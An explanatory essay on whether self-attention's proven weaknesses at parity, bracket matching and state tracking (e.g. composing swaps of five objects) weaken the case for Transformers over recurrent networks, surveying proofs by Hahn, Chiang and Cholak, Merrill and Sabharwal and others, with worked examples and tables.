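# Does self-attention's weakness on parity and state tracking undermine the case for Transformers over recurrent models?

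## The two architectures, the tasks and the argument

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text split into short pieces called tokens. It uses an operation called self-attention, which lets each position gather information directly from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for large language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text. Transformers displaced recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence in order and keep a running summary of it.

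Recurrent networks still do better than Transformers on some very simple tasks. One is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Another is state tracking, working out the current state of something after a sequence of updates, such as the order of five cups after a long series of swaps. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first formal proofs of such a weakness in self-attention. Whether it matters for language models is disputed.

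### How each layer processes a sequence

Both kinds of network turn every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In a self-attention layer, each position i computes three new vectors from its own: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer scores position j for position i by the dot product of q_i and k_j, converts the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

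$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. The sum stops at position i because a language model must not use tokens it has yet to predict. A layer computes several of these averages in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, so positions exchange information only through the averages.

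A recurrent layer works through the sequence one token at a time and updates a state s:

$$s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

The input at step t is x_t, and the function f is the same at every step. The state has a fixed size, so the layer has the same space to store information about the first thousand tokens as about the first ten.

The two layers therefore store very different amounts of data. Attention keeps a key and a value for every token so far. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one standard attention layer in a model with seven billion parameters needs 512 mebibytes to store these for a text of about 32,000 tokens, or 128 mebibytes in a common variant whose heads share keys and values. One of the paper's recurrent layers needs about 1 mebibyte, and would need no more for a text ten times as long.

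They also differ in what can run in parallel. During training the whole text is available in advance, so an attention layer computes its averages for all positions at once. An ordinary recurrent layer must finish s_{t-1} before it can start on s_t, so a text of n tokens takes n sequential steps. Linear RNNs, a newer family, restrict f so that training can avoid this wait. When generating text, both kinds of model proceed token by token. The attention layer compares each new token with a growing list of keys, while the recurrent layer does the same amount of work each time.

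### Parity on eight bits

The string 10110100 contains four ones, so its parity is even. To compute parity, a recurrent network needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts in the even state, switches when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
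| State afterwards | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | even |

A string of a million bits calls for the same rule and the same single bit of memory.

In the simplest case, an attention head at the last position of the same string weights all positions equally and uses the bits themselves as values, so its output is 4/8, or 0.5. Chiang and Cholak (2022) note in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that attention always averages, so the first layer obtains the share of ones and not their number. For some tasks the share is enough. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a single head can decide whether ones are in the majority by comparing their share with one half.

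An average is much less useful for parity. Among strings of eight bits, a 3/8 share of ones means odd, 4/8 means even and 5/8 means odd again, so the rest of the network has to turn a smoothly rising number into an answer that alternates. The same share can also mean different answers at different lengths, since 0.5 means even for four ones in eight bits and odd for three ones in six. Changing one bit always reverses the answer, but it moves the average by 0.125 in a string of eight bits and by only 0.001 in a string of a thousand. Hahn notes that in a recurrent network that tracks parity, changing one bit flips the final state however long the string is. The property that makes parity difficult is called sensitivity, the number of input positions at which changing one symbol changes the answer. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any symbol in any string changes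 the answer.

Unequal weights and extra heads help, but the number of heads needed for parity grows with the number of bits. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that a single attention layer with no feed-forward network needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits. The eight-bit string above therefore needs eight heads.

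Extra layers are a cheaper way out. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a scheme that works by pairing. The first layer finds the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, so 10, 11, 01 and 00 become 1, 0, 1 and 0. The second layer combines these into 1 and 1, and the third combines those into 0, meaning even. Eight bits take three layers and 1,024 bits take ten. A Transformer of ordinary depth thus has ample room for short strings, and the difficulty lies in what happens as strings grow. (There are also constructions whose depth stays fixed, at the cost of more delicate arithmetic.)

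### The other test tasks

Parity is the smallest of the state-tracking tasks that researchers use to compare architectures. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes state tracking as reading a series of updates to a small world and reporting its final state. In parity, that world is a single light switch, which a 1 flips and a 0 leaves alone.

Counting requires keeping a running total. The total may be exact, as in checking that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's, or it may wrap around like the hours on a clock, as in parity, where it returns to zero on reaching two.

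A flip-flop is a circuit that remembers the last value written to it. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this as a language modeling task. Each string consists of the instructions write, ignore and read, each followed by a bit, and the bit after a read must equal the bit after the most recent write. For example, "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read" must continue with 1.

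Matching brackets means telling a well-formed string such as ([]) from a badly formed one such as ([)]. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so a reader has to keep a stack of the open brackets. The task stands in for nested clauses in grammar. If the nesting depth is limited, a finite memory is enough.

In the task of composing swaps, a model must work out where five objects in a row end up after a series of exchanges, such as swapping the first and third, then the third and fifth. The objects have 120 possible arrangements, and the order of the swaps affects the result, unlike the order of the numbers in a running total. Papers call the task S5, after the mathematical name for the set of all rearrangements of five things. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that the same structure can appear in chess games recorded only by the squares each piece leaves and enters,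 in programs that swap the values of variables, and in stories where people trade coins.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks these tasks by comparing them to computer code. The easiest case is a constant, which a program sets once. Remembering the last value written corresponds to a variable that the program may overwrite. Counting corresponds to a line like x = x + 5, where the new value depends on the old one, and S5 corresponds to lines that move values between variables. "State tracking" covers this whole range, so a model that fails at S5 may still be able to track a variable that is overwritten.

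Recall tasks test a different ability, which is retrieving or copying an item that appeared earlier. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which the input is a list of symbols followed by a position number, and the answer is the symbol at that position. Attention has the advantage here because a query can single out one key. A recurrent layer processes the list before it receives the position number, so its state must retain enough information to answer for any position. For n arbitrary bits, the state must be able to take 2^n different values, which requires n bits of memory, so no fixed-size state works for every length.

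### The case for Transformers

Vaswani and colleagues argued for attention because it is faster and connects distant tokens more directly. A recurrent layer needs n sequential operations to process n tokens, while an attention layer needs a constant number, which suits parallel processors. A signal from the first token reaches the last in one step through attention but takes n steps through recurrence, and shorter paths make long-distance connections easier to learn. However, the total work of attention grows with the square of the sequence length, which hardly mattered for the sentence-length inputs of 2017 but does matter for long documents.

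Vaswani and colleagues reported that their smaller Transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about seven times the training computation. Language models then grew by several orders of magnitude, and recurrent designs had trouble keeping up. In 2024 Bhattamishra and colleagues wrote that matching Transformers at scale had proved hard despite substantial effort, and that recall was a particular weakness.

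Mozer and colleagues, who are critics of the Transformer, offer a reason why its weakness at state tracking does so little harm. A Transformer can look back at its entire input, so it can often look up information instead of tracking it. In the 1990s researchers struggled to make recurrent networks remember one early piece of information across a long gap. This problem helped to motivate the LSTM, a recurrent network with a protected memory. The problem is trivial for a Transformer because it can still attend to the early token.

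### The argument against them

The same paper gives a current version of the opposing case. Within a single pass, information in a Transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a new state depends on the old state and a new input, the Transformer therefore has to compute it in a higher layer than the one that holds the old state. Each update moves the state further up, and after enough updates no layers are left. A recurrent model does not have this limit. The pairing scheme for parity shows that regrouping can fit many updates into a few layers, so the limit is higher than one update per layer, but a model with a fixed number of layers should still have a limit when the updates are hard enough.

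As a case against Transformers in general, this amounts to three claims.

- The failure claim: self-attention cannot do tasks such as parity and state tracking reliably, or does not learn to.
- The carry-over claim: the same weakness makes Transformers worse at modelling real text and code.
- The comparison claim: recurrent models would be better language models overall, once their own losses, above all in recall, are counted.

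Someone can accept the failure claim and reject the other two. Hahn did not treat his proofs as conclusive about practical systems, and he suggested that people use nested structure sparingly because they find it hard to process. If language rarely requires long chains of updates, a model can fail at them with little loss in performance.

Mozer and colleagues believe that ordinary conversation demands state tracking, and one of their examples is a guessing game. Asked to think of a number from 1 to 100 and reply only "higher" or "lower", Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. The slower Thinking version settled on 42 in its written reasoning and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42. This second error only weakly supports the argument about depth, because the number was already in the input, where attention could reach it, and the model did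 not need to track it.

A better test of the carry-over claim uses a synthetic task closer to what language models do. In standard tests, the model must give the state after every update, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, rewrote sequences of rearrangements as interactive code sessions in which print commands occasionally reveal the state. Linear RNNs capable of state tracking still did well and Transformers still failed. The format of the standard tests therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the result doesn't show how often real code contains such sequences.

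The comparison claim is the hardest to support, and "recurrent" is too broad a term for it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that S4 and Mamba, two well-known recurrent designs, have much the same state-tracking limits as Transformers. Even for designs that escape those limits, Merrill and colleagues acknowledge in *Olmo Hybrid* that being able to compute more does not immediately make a model better at language. They then trained hybrid models, which mix attention with recurrent layers. If a hybrid outperforms a Transformer, that is evidence against using attention alone, but it gives little reason to drop attention altogether.

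### Expressing, learning and generalising to longer inputs

"Transformers cannot do parity" can mean three different things, and arguments on both sides tend to slide between them.

An architecture's expressivity is the set of tasks that some setting of its weights can compute, whether or not training would find that setting. Whether a task counts depends heavily on the range of input lengths considered. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* counts a task as solved only if a single model is right on inputs of every length, so a network that is perfect up to a million tokens but fails on longer inputs has not solved it. Hahn's results also concern inputs of growing length, and he notes that for any maximum length one can build a Transformer that is always right up to that length.

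Learnability concerns what training finds. Chiang and Cholak wrote down the weights of a two-layer Transformer that computes parity exactly, and confirmed that it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. When they trained Transformers on the task, the models did not learn it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) notes that, by contrast, earlier recurrent models fit parity easily. A failed training run therefore does not prove that suitable weights are missing, and proving that they exist is a poor answer to the complaint that Transformers do not learn parity.

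Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. It can fail even on tasks with no state to track. Chiang and Cholak trained Transformers to say whether a string begins with a 1, and found that models trained on short strings could go wrong on longer ones. This can happen because the averaging formula gives the first symbol a smaller share of the weight as the string grows. If the first symbol's score gives it 100 times the weight of any other symbol, it holds 92% of the total weight among 10 symbols but only 9% among 1,000. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length fixes this, so the failure here came from a detail of the attention formula, not from a lack of recurrence.

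High scores at the lengths seen in training can hide the problem. *PAR* (2026) reports an experiment in which models trained on at most 16 swaps described in plain English. On the original benchmark questions, which fall within that range, every model scored between 95 and 100%. At 64 swaps, the models with a fixed number of layers scored at most 21%, and guessing would give 17%.

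## Proofs about parity and self-attention

Proofs published since 2019 largely settle whether Transformers can express parity. A Transformer with two or more layers can compute parity with suitable weights, but only under certain assumptions about how attention works and how large or precise the model's numbers may be. Most of the apparent contradictions between papers come from differences in those assumptions.

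### Average sensitivity

For most functions, sensitivity differs from one string to another. Let f be a function that turns n bits into a yes or a no, and let s_x(f) be its sensitivity at the string x. Kozachinskiy and colleagues define the average sensitivity as the mean over all 2^n strings:

$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}s_x(f)$$

Flipping any bit of any string changes its parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible value. Whether a string begins with a 1 depends on a single bit, so that function has sensitivity 1. Majority lies in between. In most strings, flipping one bit doesn't change the majority, but when the count is right at the threshold, flipping any one of about half the bits does. For n = 1,000, the average sensitivity of majority is about 25, compared with 1,000 for parity.

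### Hard attention

Hahn analyzed hard and soft attention separately. In hard attention, a head copies only the value at the position with the highest score. Developers build language models with soft attention because it is easier to train. Hahn studied hard attention because heads in trained Transformers often put most of their weight on one or a few positions.

His theorem covers any hard-attention Transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads. We can choose what share of the input bits to leave free, say 90%. If the input is long enough, we can fix the other 10% so that the output depends on at most c of the free bits, where c does not grow with the input length. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model must be wrong on one of the two strings and cannot compute parity.

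The proof removes the layers one by one. In the first layer, the score a head gives to a position depends on the bit there, so each position has a highest possible score. The proof ranks the positions by that score and fixes a bit near the top of the ranking to the value that gives its position the highest score possible there. The head can then never select a lower-ranked position, which leaves only a few candidates. The hard part is doing this for every head at every position while fixing few bits. Hahn fixed bits at random and showed that, with nonzero probability, the choice works for all the heads at once. Each vector in the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so the layer can be treated as part of the input and the argument repeated for the next layer.

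This argument holds regardless of the size of the weights, the precision of the numbers or the form of the feed-forward networks. However, c grows very quickly with depth. In the step that removes a layer, c becomes c(2^c kH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that must be large for the proof to work. Even with one head and k set to only 10, c is 21 after one layer and more than 400 million after two. The theorem therefore rules out a solution that works for all lengths, but gives no useful limit for texts of realistic length.

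Hahn's argument works only for tasks where fixing a small part of the input cannot settle the answer. It therefore doesn't cover some simple tasks, such as checking that a string contains only ones. A head can do this by attending to any zero, since a single zero settles the answer.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, generalised the result by proving that hard attention to a single position can recognise only languages in AC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that parity lies outside AC0, and Hahn took the idea of fixing inputs from that work. Majority also lies outside AC0, but Hao and colleagues showed that hard attention can compute it if a head averages over all the positions that tie for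 the highest score. The limit therefore comes from reading one position at a time, which real attention does not have to do.

### Soft attention and the influence of one bit

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, the kind used in actual Transformers. If one symbol other than the last changes in an input of length n, the final vector at the last position moves by at most K/n, where K depends on the weights and the number of layers.

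The reason is that attention has to share its weight among n positions. Suppose that every score lies between −A and A. The largest weight that any single position can receive is then

$$a_{ij}\le\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}}\le\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

With A = 1 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.7%. The vector at the changed position may change a lot, but the change reaches every other position only through a weight of this size. In the next layer, a head averages over one position that has changed a lot and many that have changed by about 1/n, so its output again changes by an amount on the order of 1/n. Each further layer increases K but does not change the factor of 1/n.

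This limits how confident the model can be about parity. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, yet the model must give them almost the same score. If a head averages all the bits equally, and the rest of the network can magnify a difference in that average by at most ten, then flipping one bit in a 1,000-bit string moves the average by 0.001 and the final score by at most 0.01. The model does best on both strings by scoring one at +0.005 and the other at −0.005, which the standard conversion of scores to probabilities, 1/(1+e^{−s}), turns into a 50.1% probability for the right answer.

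| Bits in the string | Change in the average from one flip | Best probability for the right answer | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 62.2% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 51.2% | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50.1% | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 50.01% | 0.9996 |

Hahn considered random strings that can end only after an even number of ones. He proved that a soft-attention model's loss at predicting the next symbol converges to the loss of a model that ignores parity.

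The result assumes a fixed number of layers, fixed weights, position vectors of bounded size, and Lipschitz-continuous functions at each position, which can magnify a difference by at most a fixed factor. It limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% will be correct every time if it picks the more probable answer. Hahn explained that he could not expect equally strong limits on accuracy, because proving them would settle a long-open question about TC0, a class of highly parallel computations.

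At a length of 1,000, the bound also depends heavily on A. If scores can reach 3, one position can take 29% of the weight, and if they can reach 4, it can take 75%. A single bit can therefore have a strong influence in a text of ordinary length. This helps a great deal in deciding whether a string begins with a 1, but much less in computing parity, which depends equally on every bit. The weights sum to one, so a head that gives 75% to one bit leaves 25% for the other 999.

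### A two-layer Transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak built a Transformer by hand with two layers and two heads per layer. A marker token sits at position 0, where the model gives its answer. Let n be the number of tokens, including the marker, and let k be the number of ones. Each position i receives two extra numbers, i/n and a sign that is +1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd.

In the first layer, a head weights all positions equally and so obtains k/n. It also obtains 1/n, because exactly one token is the marker. Every position now has the share of ones next to its own relative position i/n. The feed-forward network compares the two by computing

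$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\Big]$$

This equals 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so the network has flagged position k. For the string 10110100, which has four ones, it flags position 4. The bit at that position doesn't affect the result, because the network uses the position to represent the count.

The second layer determines whether the flag is on an odd or an even position. One head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the model subtracts the second head's output from the first's. The difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. For the example string, the difference is negative, so k is even.

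The construction always gives the right answer, but its final score is tiny. When n is even, the score's size is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c controls how strongly the heads' attention favors their positions. Since tanh(c) is always below 1, the score at n = 1,000 is at most 0.000002, which gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.00005%. Hahn's bound allows larger scores, of order 1/n.

To restore the confidence, Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation, a rescaling step that ordinary Transformers already contain. It subtracts the mean from the numbers in a vector and divides by their spread:

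$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)+\varepsilon}}$$

"Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention" adds a layer that places the final score s and its negative −s in a vector of zeros, then applies layer normalization. If ε, the small constant normally added to the variance before dividing, is zero, the division rescales this vector to the same standard size however small s was, so the result depends only on the sign of s. Multiplying by a constant can then make the model arbitrarily confident. In the paper's tests, the loss no longer depended on string length.

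In practice ε is never zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building Transformers by hand for proofs, defines it as a small positive constant that keeps the arithmetic stable. Chiang and Cholak used 0.00001 in their training runs, which limits the magnification in one normalisation to about 316 times. A score of 0.000002 then becomes about 0.0006, which leaves the prediction very close to a coin flip. Consistent with this, they measured a lower loss with a positive ε than without normalisation, but the loss still rose towards one bit as strings grew.

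The construction does not contradict Hahn's theorem. As the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out, Hahn assumed Lipschitz-continuous functions and measured success by the model's probabilities. Without layer normalisation, the construction is Lipschitz-continuous, but its probabilities do not meet Hahn's standard for success. Adding layer normalisation with ε = 0 lets it meet that standard, but the model is then no longer Lipschitz-continuous because normalisation can magnify differences without limit.

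Hahn later proved, with Mark Rofin, how much magnification a task requires. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* they show that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Blowup}^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}$$

Here C grows with the size of the weights, H is the number of heads, and Blowup measures the combined magnification of the normalisation steps. At n = 1,000 the first term on the right is about 12 for parity, 0.3 for majority and 0.01 for the first bit. At n = 1,000,000 it is about 270 for parity and no larger than before for the other two. A model that computes parity therefore needs larger weights or more magnification as its inputs grow. This bound matches which tasks are easy for Transformers better than the 1/n bound does, since the 1/n bound makes even the first bit look difficult. Hahn and Rofin also prove that tiny changes to such a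 model's weights spoil its answers on long strings, and they use this to explain why training rarely produces one.

### Why one layer is too few

Chiang and Cholak's position code, i/n, depends on the input length n. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence but used a third layer. They left open whether a single layer is enough.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved in 2026 that it cannot. Their proof uses average sensitivity. A standard way to prove such limits is to split the input between two people and show that they would have to exchange a lot of information, but this fails for parity because each person can report the parity of their half in one bit.

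Suppose that the last bit is fixed. A head at the last position computes a weighted average, and each term in it depends on one other bit. The result is therefore one linear expression in the bits divided by another. A feed-forward network of fixed size then processes a fixed number of such fractions. Using a theorem from logic, the authors show that the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits determine the final answer, and that the degree of these polynomials does not grow with n. A theorem by Daniel Kane limits how often flipping a bit can change the sign of such a polynomial. For any function f that a one-layer Transformer computes, it follows that

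$$\mathrm{as}(f)=O\big(\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(1)}\big)$$

Parity on strings of length n has average sensitivity n, so one layer cannot compute it for long enough strings. The proof holds even with infinitely precise numbers and any positional encoding, including encodings that depend on the length. The bound on average sensitivity is close to the best possible, since one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows as the square root of n. The bound doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail, because its constants and logarithmic factors are unspecified.

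The assumption that matters most is the fixed size of the feed-forward network. If it may grow, one layer is enough. The head computes k/n, and the network uses one hidden unit for each possible count, with alternating signs, to turn the count into odd or even. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, worked out what this costs. If the function applied after attention is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most p, and the layer has h heads, then

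$$h\,p\ge\frac{n}{4}$$

For 1,000 bits, the number of heads times the degree must be at least 250, for example ten heads and degree 25. Longer value vectors do not lower this minimum. Hsu derived a similar bound for standard feed-forward networks of fixed depth. In that bound, the number of heads times a power of the network's width must grow almost in proportion to n, unless the gap between the scores for odd and even is extremely small.

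This also explains why a second layer helps so much. The two-layer construction runs the same small network at every position, so n positions make n comparisons with the count. With a single layer, only the network at the final position contributes to the answer, so it has to make all the distinctions itself.

### Four layers without the impractical assumptions

All the earlier constructions used something that ordinary language models lack. Some needed length-dependent position codes or layer normalisation with ε = 0, and they often failed under causal masking, the rule that a position cannot use later tokens. Chiang and Cholak's flag, for example, requires the total count at every position, but under causal masking only the last position can compute it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues gave a four-layer construction that avoids all these problems.

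| Construction | Layers | Attention | Position code independent of length | Works without ε = 0 | Works with causal masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | soft | no | yes, but with fading confidence | no |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | soft | yes | yes | no |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | hard | yes (uses only a start token) | no | yes |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | soft | yes | yes | yes |

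The new construction also uses positions to represent the count, but only the last position needs the count. The first layer divides the string into a fixed number of interleaved strings, so that each has few ones for its length. It adds a 1 to each string so that no count is zero. The number of strings is even, so the added ones do not change the overall parity. The next two layers convert the count k of each string into a quantity from which the last position can calculate attention scores. In the fourth layer, the score at position k exceeds all the others by an amount of the order of n^6. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so nearly all the weight goes to position k. The head reads +1 there if k is even and −1 if it is odd, and the last feed-forward network combines the results for all the strings.

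Confidence no longer fades with length, even without layer normalisation. Hahn's K/n bound does not apply because it requires bounded attention scores, and here the scores grow with the position codes, which grow with the position. The growth is only polynomial, an improvement on the 2025 construction, which had no stated limit on how fast its codes grow. But the codes still involve terms of the order of n^10, or 10^30 for a string of 1,000 bits, so rounding errors would probably ruin the calculation in the low-precision arithmetic of real language models.

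### Which statements about parity survive

Transformers can compute parity for strings of any length with only two layers if the arithmetic is exact. The pairing scheme needs more layers as the string grows, but Transformers in general do not. However, hard attention to single positions cannot compute parity at all lengths, and neither can one layer of fixed size. A Transformer with soft attention must become less confident on long strings if its weights, position codes and magnification all stay bounded.

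The negative claim is most realistic when it assumes limited precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a soft-attention Transformer whose numbers have the same fixed number of bits at every length recognises only languages in AC0, which excludes parity. If the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the length, the limit widens to TC0, which includes parity. Rounding also matters in practice. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the fraction of ones in 1,000 bits is stored as the same number whether there are 600 ones or 601. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* notes that the details of rounding can change what a model can compute, so "fixed precision" can cover several different assumptions. A recurrent network avoids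 the issue for parity because it needs only one bit of state.

Chiang and Cholak also distinguished between recognising a language, giving its strings confident probabilities and learning to recognise it. They showed that a Transformer can recognise a language without giving its strings confident probabilities, and that being able to give confident probabilities does not mean it will learn to recognise the language. They also doubted that confidence is a useful measure of expressivity, because it can depend on the value of ε in layer normalisation. The proofs therefore only partly support the claim that self-attention fails on parity. They show that it has no robust, general solution of the kind that a recurrent network has, but they do not rule out every solution.

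### Hahn's view of natural language

Hahn chose parity partly for its connection to meaning. To evaluate "it is not true that it is not true that Ann left", a reader has to know whether the number of negations is odd or even. He also proved limits for matching two types of bracket. The earlier text determines whether the next closing bracket should be round or square, but on long inputs a soft-attention model that satisfies his assumptions can end up close to guessing. This result also depends on its assumptions. The 2023 survey describes a later construction that generates correctly nested brackets by combining soft and hard attention with position codes that depend on the length.

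Hahn thought the most immediate implications of his work were theoretical. The proofs confirmed a suspicion that models built only from attention are more limited than recurrent ones. But he also took the success of Transformers as a sign that much of language can be modelled well by methods too weak for the grammars that theoretical linguists usually assume.

Hahn suggested that people nest clauses sparingly because deep nesting is hard to process. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most readers cannot follow it. He pointed out that some psychological models of reading resemble self-attention: a reader who reaches a new word retrieves earlier chunks of the sentence from memory. These models also predict trouble with deep nesting, because they cannot count brackets. If these models are right, people and Transformers share a weakness that ordinary text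 would rarely expose. Hahn offered this as a possible reason and did not test it on text. He also noted that both recurrent models and Transformers still struggled with difficult tests of grammar, even when they predicted text well, so the ability to track parity had not given recurrent models a reliable command of syntax.

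## Proofs about tracking a changing state

Parity is hard for self-attention, but it depends only on the number of ones. The result of a series of swaps also depends on their order. If three cups stand in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. The count of each kind of swap is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the final order of the cups.

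Proofs that Transformers cannot handle long sequences of swaps depend on the unproved conjecture that two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, differ.

### Two classes of parallel computation

Both classes group problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited processors. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

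TC0 is the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k, or at most k, of them are ones. Parity belongs to TC0. For eight bits, a circuit can test for each of the odd counts 1, 3, 5 and 7, using two threshold gates and an AND gate per count, and combine the results with an OR gate. This method takes three layers for any input length, with 13 gates for eight bits and 1,501 for 1,000 bits.

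In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow logarithmically with n. Composing swaps of five objects is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most researchers believe it contains more.

Composing swaps of five objects is also NC1-complete, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into this one. Merrill and colleagues trace this to a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. His method represents "true" by a particular rearrangement and "false" by leaving everything in place. To compute "P and Q", we apply the rearrangement for P, then the one for Q, then undo P, then undo Q. If either statement is false, the remaining steps cancel, but if both are true, some rearrangement is left over because order matters.

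With five objects, we can choose rearrangements whose leftover can serve as an input to the next "and", so the method works for formulas nested to any depth. With four or fewer objects, the leftovers disappear after a few levels. Each level makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit ten gates deep becomes a sequence of about a million rearrangements. If fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates could compose swaps of five objects, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

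### Why Transformers stay within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has at most some constant times log n bits. (The proof also limits how much memory the feed-forward networks may need.) Twenty bits can distinguish about a million positions, so a vector can point to any position in the text but cannot store the whole text. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits at every length. This is more restrictive on long enough inputs, so the TC0 limit applies to them too.

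The proof converts the Transformer into a circuit. A calculation on a few short numbers has few enough possible inputs that a circuit can store all the answers in a table. Two ten-bit numbers, for example, need about a million rows. Attention must also add up contributions from all n positions, and threshold circuits can add n numbers at a fixed depth. Each Transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit layers, and so does a Transformer with a fixed number of layers.

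Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such Transformer can compose swaps of five objects correctly at every length. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to attention, which cannot combine a whole sequence of updates while fully accounting for their order.

Merrill and Sabharwal argue that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes Transformers fast to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggest that the limit might help by steering training towards useful solutions, but say they have no evidence for this.

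The theorem applies only to inputs above some length, which it does not specify. It concerns exact solutions, so a model that is usually right does not contradict it. It also excludes models that read back their own output, as in chain of thought.

### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which introduced the StateBench benchmark in November 2026, ranks tasks in four levels. The ranking rests on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows how to build any system with finitely many states from a chain of simple components, much as multiplying primes gives any whole number. A task's level depends on which components it needs.

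| Level (technical name) | Code example | Component needed | What Transformers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | A switch that stays on once set | All of it with fixed precision |
| Overwriting (aperiodic) | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A memory for the last value written | Only part of it with mixed precision |
| Self-reference (soluble) | `x = x + 5` | A counter that wraps around | All of it with logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention |
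| Any finite tracking (general finite) | `x = y`, as used in swaps | Rearrangements that do not reduce to counters | Not all of it, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

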